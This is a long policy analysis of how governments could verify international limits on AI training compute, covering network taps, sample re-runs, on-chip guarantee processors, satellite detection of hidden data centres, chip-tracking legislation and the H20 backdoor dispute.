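An optical splitter is a passive component that divides a beam of light, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which matters because nobody has a dependable way to prove that an advanced chip contains no backdoor.

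Very short messages would still leak, since an inspector could hash every likely word and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) behind each hash. They calculate that an operator with 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

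The method assumes that the device sits on the only route out of the data centre, so inspectors would also have to rule out a hidden radio or an extra cable. It makes it harder to get the results of forbidden work out unnoticed but doesn't prevent the work itself, and some information could still leak through small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues designed the method for data centres that answer customers' requests. A training run happens mostly inside the data centre, so inspectors would probably want devices on the internal connections as well.

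So far the evidence consists of calculations and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. Other engineers have built equipment that rewrites addressing information at such speeds, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Showing that a complete device can withstand specialists' attempts to defeat it will be harder, and Cankaya and colleagues have yet to build one. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

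### Re-running a sample

Suppose the operator declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and submits hashes of the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's internal numbers. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random. The operator sends the code, data and snapshots for those stretches to a separate data centre that the two governments have built and secured together. Computers there start from one snapshot, repeat the training and check whether they reach the next, and the inspectors are told only whether the result matched.

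They don't need to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the operator's records are false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in 1,000, however many records there were in total. If the operator falsified only one in 10,000, the chance would fall to 27%.

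An exact match can also be hard to get because chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator can cheat within that tolerance. Identical chips running identical software in the same way can already reproduce some work exactly, so this problem may shrink. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also design code and data to pass a partial re-run while concealing something else. Ansari reports that nobody has yet proved the existing methods secure or made them work at the scale of a frontier training run.

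The shared data centre may be the hardest part to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", because both governments would put some of their most valuable secrets into it.

### When something looks wrong

Most irregularities in a data centre this size would be innocent. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day. Inspectors who treated every interruption as a violation would soon exhaust the operator's patience, and a cheating operator could disguise some violations as breakdowns.

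Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation. If they weren't satisfied, they would carry out a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks on one part of the site. After that, they could demand a temporary pause in the work or impose partial penalties. In the example, a failed re-run might lead to questions about a faulty chip. If the meters also showed 5 million unlogged chip-hours, the inspectors would have good reason to visit the site, check the chips against the registry and trace the cables.

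The agreement would have to say whether the operator could refuse inspectors entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

Even clear evidence of a forbidden run might not show whether the customer renting the chips, the company that owns them or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues would require companies and governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that promptly reported a violation would look less guilty than one that waited for foreign inspectors to find it.

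### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors need to check that the operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work is allowed, that known clusters of chips do no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden. They then describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
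|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip records traces of its own work for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declarations | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
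| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total work, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Almost ready to use | A loyal group of accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
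| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and eavesdroppers look for violations | May not need the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The scheme still works when one layer fails, as long as the others cover all four tasks. Suppose three layers each look for a hidden cluster, with independent chances of 50%, 40% and 30% of finding it. Together they have a 79% chance. If the best layer fails completely, the other two still have a 58% chance.

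The scheme fails if any one of its tasks fails completely. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, a sensible cheat would hide a cluster and have only a 20% chance of being caught.

The layers are also less independent than they appear in the table. Network taps and analog sensors both rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so a flaw in those clusters could disable both. A government that intimidated its engineers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Harack and colleagues think methods that rely on staff are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, whereas Baker and colleagues say a full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone. Harack and colleagues' caution seems wiser for a secret state project, because the government could choose a small and loyal staff.

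### Guarantee processors

The most ambitious version of checking at the chip, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a second processor beside each AI accelerator. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this guarantee processor, which would count the calculations and record hashes of the data. It could then issue a signed statement, for example that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. It could also block work that broke agreed rules. If someone opened its enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the accelerator.

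Both governments would have to trust the design and the factory, and they might well disagree over who should control them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international team justify each design choice in the open, because a deliberate weakness can be very hard to spot afterwards. It also proposes placing inspectors at the factory and thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000, including taking detailed images of its circuits. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, there would be a 63% chance of picking at least one for testing, rising to about 95% with 3,000.

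Random tests are therefore a good defence against a government that wants to alter enough devices for a large secret training run, but not against theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device might be enough to get a powerful model out of the system, and a single altered device would have a 99.9% chance of escaping the tests.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had made one or tested the design against physical attacks. A cheaper option is to adapt the counters already on the H100, which track its calculations and power use. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the owner could interfere with them through the chip's internal software.

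Another existing feature, confidential computing, lets a chip process data that even the chip's owner can't see. Inspectors could use it to run an agreed test on a secret model. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, however, and Ansari, drawing on earlier work, says Nvidia's version of the feature didn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia planned to add this.

### How soon could this work?

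In an Oxford-led report, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They think states could already verify promises to pool AI resources for a common project and, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse, promises to share chips or knowledge about AI risks. Rivals would need a few years of serious effort before they could verify limits on each other's training runs, though the report's summary table gives five years. Verification devices outside the chip might take only several months of concentrated work to design and install, but they say the difficulty, cost and time of doing this at scale remain uncertain.

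They reached this conclusion after making four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a training run over many sites and lose little efficiency, so small data centres matter too.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

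These assumptions make the technical conclusion more convincing. The political assumptions are less pessimistic, because "serious effort" would require rivals to fund the work, open their data centres and build a neutral one together.

Ansari is more pessimistic about the hardware. He rated 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and how useful they would be for different kinds of agreement. Several of those best suited to a treaty still need research, including meters built into chips, proof of how a model was trained, and switches that could turn chips off. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. He puts the total at six to eight years or more. By then other countries may make more of their own advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to insist on special features. He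 expects this around 2032 in his pessimistic case and around 2036 in his optimistic one.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Ansari's long timetable is for new features inside chips, and Harack and colleagues agree that these would take years to spread. Harack and colleagues have more hope for equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres, such as network taps, which Ansari doesn't list separately among his 20 mechanisms. Ansari also says that physical inspections are available now, that chip registries are fairly close, and that both are well suited to a treaty. An agreement could begin with inspections and registries and add better instruments later.

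Both forecasts are informed guesses. Ansari based his ratings on published work, without a formal survey of experts. The more optimistic reports also share some authors. Scher, Aarne and Baker's co-author Miles Brundage all contributed to Harack and colleagues' report, so the agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

Governments in a hurry could make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet. That would make an early agreement possible, but governments would have to give up more security for the same level of transparency.

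### Why research is harder to check

Better algorithms may weaken any limit on compute, so some advocates of a halt to advanced AI want to restrict research too. Scher, who helped write a draft treaty of this kind, has listed 28 ways to check compliance.

Research requires far less equipment than a frontier training run. Scher cites a 2025 study of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these techniques with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or with around 10^21 FLOP in total, a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the data-centre example. Eight H100s need about eight kilowatts of power, roughly as much as three electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

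Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth keeping. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every large training run might therefore notice a new technique that nobody had permission to develop. Scher thinks this is one of the most valuable checks, though it would miss a technique used only on secret chips.

Forbidden research is also hard to define. Inspectors can compare a measurement with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might also help someone build a forbidden model, and researchers often can't predict where an idea will lead. Scher's catalogue leaves open which research to ban.

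The 28 methods fall into four groups. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher admits that the last three, and two others, are not verification in the usual sense.

Many of the methods involve watching people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to monitor. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could screen a company's code and pass on only suspected violations. For secret projects, he puts most faith in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who might receive money or asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial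 crimes pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, though a scientist in a secret state laboratory would risk far more than a banker.

Some of these measures would be very intrusive, and a government could easily use them to persecute its critics or suppress harmless work. They could also become less effective if AI systems took over most AI research. A secret project would then need few human experts, so fewer people might inform on it, and inspectors would again have to look for a small number of chips.

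## Where would AI verification break down?

Inspectors could monitor known chips much more easily than they could find unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use this difference to work out which part of a compute agreement would fail first. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping chips at monitored sites within the rules, making sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding the chips a state kept back when the agreement began.

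### The three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could keep monitored chips within the rules because, if cameras, meters and re-runs leave doubt about what a data centre is doing, someone can cut its power as a last resort and easily confirm that the power stays off. This works as well for 1,000 chips as for 100,000. Gentler methods are less dependable. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the kind of test that Ansari had found missing in April. Their software recognized training 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest disguised cases.

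New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few factories make them, and even a rough comparison of a company's purchases with the chips at its sites can reveal a large gap. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

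If inspectors lost track of a factory's output, governments could halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now, because it would be too large and complex. Chinese factories are harder to verify, since China's government would have to let foreigners count the chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. That would still be far more than a 10,000-chip site needs.

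If inspectors track every new chip, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, so in principle they have to find it only once. But the search gets harder as a violation requires fewer chips, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of those to rule out.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What the cooling equipment looks like | Compute in 90 days |
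|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000, which excludes the millions of American businesses that use similar amounts of power for other purposes.

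The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single project, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognize data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones. The limit also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

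The tasks might fail in a different order between rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Cutting the power is a reliable last resort only if the other government allows it. A state can also defeat the supposedly easy task by refusing to admit inspectors.

### Chips that nobody has located

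Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but located only 15% of the total. Owners are relatively easy to trace because five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The chip totals are in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100, so they differ from the number of physical chips.

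Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced, which would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

The 15% figure is already out of date. By September 2026, the database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. It includes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Outsiders can evidently find and measure a big site inside China without the government's help. But Epoch AI told 404 Media that some sites appear in no news report or database,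 and the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's cooling capacity can also be too high or too low by a factor of two.

The world total is itself uncertain. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of all the chips that would remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI also estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

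ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's compute, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Both are more than double the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the lower ChinaTalk figure includes smuggled chips and access to Western cloud services. Even so, if China declared 1.5 million at the start of an agreement, American inspectors would have no reliable way to tell whether that was everything, the same problem Allied inspectors had with German weapons after 1919.

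### What a hidden site could do

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing 10 megawatts is at the edge of what satellites reliably find. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips could complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

That is probably somewhat more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but only about a sixteenth of the largest known training run as of July 2026. That run was for xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish these figures, so some newer models may have used more than Grok 4.

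The result looks very different next to the proposed limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals from 2025 to ban training runs above a fixed size.

| Size of run | What it corresponds to | Time for the hidden site to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft treaty on superintelligence | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Ban in a second proposal; also the European Union's threshold for extra duties | 29 days |
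| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 | 4 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban in the other two proposals | 8 years |

One of the two looser proposals would also ban any cluster faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, the rated speed of 10,000 H100s.

The answer depends on several guesses. At the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, a megawatt supports only about 480 H100-equivalents, so a 10-megawatt site with the same chips would have 4,800. At 30% utilization, it would perform about 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the most computing power of any data centre that Epoch AI covers, a megawatt supports almost 1,200. If a hidden 10-megawatt site had as many per megawatt, ran for 180 days and used 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is rated about twice as fast, it would reach about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

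A single site of this size could therefore easily break a strict limit but couldn't match the frontier. How much this matters depends on what the governments fear. If they mainly fear falling behind, an old hidden site becomes less worrying each year, because the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. But if they fear a specific capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the risk depends on whether 3 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to produce it, however large everyone else's data centres are.

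### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, though researchers disagree about how fast this happens. The hidden site is short of Grok 4's training compute by a factor of 16. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, the site would make up the difference in about two and a half years. It would take four years if the compute needed only halved each year, and about 14 months if it fell tenfold each year.

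Chips are also improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so 10 megawatts will support more computing in future. However, a cheater benefits from this only by obtaining new chips, which inspectors would be tracking. A better algorithm also works on old chips, so a cheater can use it without smuggling in new ones.

Over time, more ordinary models cross any fixed compute threshold. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI expects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 if trends continue. Officials who have to review all these models will want to raise the threshold, with good reason, and Ansari reports a recommendation that the European Union raise its own from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. But better algorithms are also a good reason to lower it, and no single threshold can address both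 concerns.

Training compute has never been a precise measure of what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any other model but wasn't rated much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Developers also use more compute after the main training run. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model the size of Grok 4, that would be at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about two weeks' work for the hidden site and below a threshold of 10^25. Developers can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, or run a finished model for longer on each question, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without a new training run. If someone has already published a capable model, a hidden site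 can run copies of it without training anything.

Negotiators could write extra limits to cover some of this. The draft treaty on superintelligence has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for work on a model after its main training. But each extra limit is lower than the main one, so it applies to smaller clusters, which inspectors are least likely to find. Ansari concludes that governments will eventually have to supplement compute thresholds with tests of what models can do. Those tests would measure the right thing, but inspectors could run them only on models they know exist.

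Distributed training also weakens the threshold. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and Ansari cites 2025 research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If this works for frontier models, a state could combine several small sites instead of building one large enough to spot by satellite. Ansari thinks frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade. But 10 billion parameters is small by current standards, and it isn't clear that training over slow connections can keep up with training in one place.

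Companies may split a run between several cloud providers to stay under a reporting limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a way to detect this from what cloud providers can realistically observe. The method would help against a company that rents its chips, but much less against a government that owns all the sites, because that government also controls the records.

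### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that asking for more access, the obvious response when outside observation reveals less and less, can make things worse between rivals.

His example is an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors watch it. Neither side has to stop training, so the agreement provides only warning. Suppose the monitors ask one government for records of how each large cluster is used. That government realizes that several months of records would reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments and how reliable the country's chips are, so it provides less detail. The other side is then less sure that its rival is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the gaps to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear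 of spying.

AI speeds up the loop because software that gets better at finding violations also gets better at inferring secrets, even from records that seemed harmless when a government released them. A cautious government would have to consider what its rival could learn from today's records in ten years.

The loop isn't inevitable. Washington and Moscow settled their 1990 dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk and kept inspecting. But the missiles and the machine stayed much the same while the two sides argued. In AI, the software that analyses the evidence and the amount of compute that counts as dangerous could both change within a year.

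Daley calls his remedy filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder does part of this by giving inspectors only hashes.

The timing of reports shows how hard it is to verify compliance without exposing a laboratory's research. If the system reported the start and size of every run, it would reveal the laboratory's research schedule to a rival. A quarterly report confirming that no run had passed the limit would reveal almost nothing else. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s can pass 10^25 FLOP in three days, and its operator could copy the model many times before the quarter ended. Daley himself says that detecting a run this late provides information but no warning.

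An alarm might be a reasonable compromise. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the limit, without examining code or data. A treaty version could stay silent until a run reached, say, half the permitted size. Until then, the rival would learn very little, and the alarm would still leave time to ask questions. Both governments would still have to trust the device that counted the chip-hours.

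The bigger weakness is that filterability mostly helps at declared sites, and does less to find hidden chips. A government that suspects a military building contains a data centre will want to look inside. A narrow measurement, such as power use, might sometimes be enough, since a building that uses only 200 kilowatts can't be running 10,000 H100s. Otherwise, inspectors will have to go inside, where they will see whatever else the building contains.

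Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could make his remedy work against a hostile state, and notes that researchers have so far tested the underlying methods on only six narrow tasks. He expects the remedy to slow the loop rather than break it. Promises about inspectors' data wouldn't restrain the intelligence agencies, because they collect their own.

### Making cheating risky

Advocates of verification reply that inspectors don't have to find everything. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment needs to leave evidence of tampering, not to resist every attack. Daley wants cheating to be detectable early enough for others to respond. On this view, a government considering a hidden site has to worry about every way others might discover it, and can't be sure which will work.

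Baker and colleagues list several sources of evidence that don't depend on recognizing a building from above. A data centre needs many specialized parts besides chips, so the suppliers of those parts have useful records. Inspectors can compare a declared building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Social media posts can reveal a construction site.

Trade statistics have already provided evidence of this sort. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and finding it required no on-site inspections. But Epoch AI published this in September 2026, long after the servers had arrived. Layered evidence can eventually expose cheating but still come too late to stop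 a three-month training run.

It also works better against large schemes than small ones. To match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, a state would need about 16 hidden sites of 10,000 chips. If each had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that others would find at least one is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

A cheat with a single site would face only a 10% chance of detection. With the first set of numbers in the simplified model of inspection, a 40% chance was enough to deter cheating, so the risk would deter a cheat with 16 sites but not one with a single site. In practice, the 16 sites' chances of detection wouldn't be independent. The sites would probably share staff and suppliers, so one informant could expose them all, but a method of concealment that worked at one site might also protect the others.

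The 81% chance of discovery assumes that the cheat needs 16 sites. Once better algorithms have cut the compute required by a factor of 16, one site is enough, and the chance drops to 10%.

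## Would separate blocs make shared verification harder?

Inspectors could count most new chips at a handful of factories only because nearly all the factories that matter are in the American-led group or among its close partners. If China builds its own complete chip industry, inspectors will need access to factories on both sides. But two organized groups may reach an agreement more easily than dozens of separate states, and the American group is already trying out some of the tools an agreement would need.

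### Losing the common count

When Chinese companies bought most of their best chips from Nvidia, its sales records gave American officials a rough starting figure for China's computing power. Those records now cover less of that power. As Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling the H200 to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

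Sales of chipmaking equipment provide similar clues about Chinese factories. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and an engineer who repairs one of its machines can probably tell how hard the factory is working. The MATCH Act would restrict more of these sales. An earlier version would also have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require American permission. These restrictions may well slow Chinese chipmaking, but would also leave fewer foreigners who know what the factories can do.

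### The H20 dispute

Even if both sides agreed on the number of chips, each would have to decide whether to trust devices the other had designed. In 2025 China and Nvidia argued about whether to trust the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls.

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to make chip companies track the location of exported chips. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. In the notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator referred to the lawmakers' demands and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The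 notice did not describe a specific backdoor.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and could not be controlled remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that any built-in switch would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia did accept optional software that the user controls.

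China's government had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had warned about foreign chips and suggested using domestic ones for sensitive jobs. By mid-August officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The accusation may therefore have been partly meant to help Huawei. But a bill that Congress had not passed was enough to make the accusation plausible, whether or not the regulator believed it.

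Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the matter because it is so difficult to prove that a chip has no backdoor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a flaw in a circuit design bought from another company, alter the chemistry of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging. A software update couldn't fix any of these. American inspectors would have the same difficulty checking a Huawei chip.

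### The Chip Security Act

The Chinese regulator was alluding to the Chip Security Act. The House version had sponsors from both parties, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would have required chips to include mechanisms for verifying their location anywhere in the world, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

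Lawmakers later loosened the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not require chipmakers to include location trackers or remote shutdown. Commerce could instead choose on-site audits or legal attestations, which are signed company declarations. The deadline for the first requirements moved from 180 days after enactment to a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would need ten more officials and cost $12 million by 2031, a very small budget for tracking a worldwide trade.

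The chip industry still objected. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president called the proposed mechanisms "potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. Nvidia belongs to the association. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could track chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster admits that they never put this in writing.

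A US bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence package. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed that package every year for half a century.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The software isn't a hardware kill switch, so the requirement doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial that its chips have one. But a Chinese regulator would be very likely to notice that the software is no longer optional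 for these customers.

### From export enforcement to a treaty

A signed, timed reply from a chip could help enforce an export ban or a treaty, but the two uses differ in which chips must reply and who receives the replies. The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported American chips, with the results going to the Commerce Department, to keep the chips away from China and other countries of concern. Chips that stay in the United States would be exempt. Under a treaty between equals, chips on both sides would have to reply, and each government would need to know that the other couldn't fake or suppress the replies.

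Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the Chip Security Act is "about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Commerce said November's rule on renting chips abroad was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, The Vanguard USA reports. If Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed location checks in the AI talks, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the results would help him enforce the export controls.

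Export enforcement also gives smugglers a reason to practise defeating the tracker. By the time a treaty adopted the tracker, people working for one of the parties might have spent years looking for weaknesses. That would make it less trustworthy, but it would also have been tested against people trying to cheat, which location checks badly need.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, is more hopeful in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The March version of the act would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty. They would help the United States check other countries' declarations, but they would help China much less, because it would have to trust a list that its rival had compiled and that left out every chip that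 stayed in America.

### Third countries and separate rules

Data centres in third countries make it harder to decide which government is responsible for a training run. Suppose a Singaporean company owns 20,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. If a treaty made the United States and China each responsible for its own territory, neither would have to declare the laboratory's run. If it made them responsible for their own companies, China would have to account for work in a building that its officials had no right to enter. The American rental rule already depends on the customer's ultimate parent company rather than the building's location, but China has not agreed to define responsibility that way.

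Malaysia could solve this by declaring the site itself and admitting inspectors from both sides. A firm member of one bloc might admit only inspectors from the state that leads its bloc. Hedging states therefore help verification, and pressuring them to choose a side could eliminate some of the few places that both sides might be able to inspect.

The blocs could also measure the same thing differently. Suppose both forbid undeclared clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. One bloc counts 16-bit arithmetic, which puts a cluster of 6,000 H100s at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The other counts 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the figure to 1.2 × 10^19. The same cluster could then pass one bloc's inspection and fail the other's, even if its operator was honest. Engineers could easily agree on a conversion here, but not on how to compare two different safety tests of a model. This is mostly a future concern,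 because neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has inspectors yet.

### What two blocs make easier

The 62 states in the two organizations form 1,891 pairs, and in a treaty among separate states, any pair might disagree over inspection. If each group let its leader negotiate, there would be only one pair of negotiators. The leaders would still have to persuade their members afterwards, but members can settle much among themselves, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact each did when they divided their tank quotas.

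Aarne and Petrie call two blocs the ideal number for one of their designs, in which each bloc makes its own version of the guarantee processor beside an AI chip. The chip locks if the outputs of the two versions differ, so a backdoor in one is useless without a matching backdoor in the other. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it didn't expect the blocs to collude. They suggest that the duplication might raise the overhead from about 5% to 10%, which seems a modest increase.

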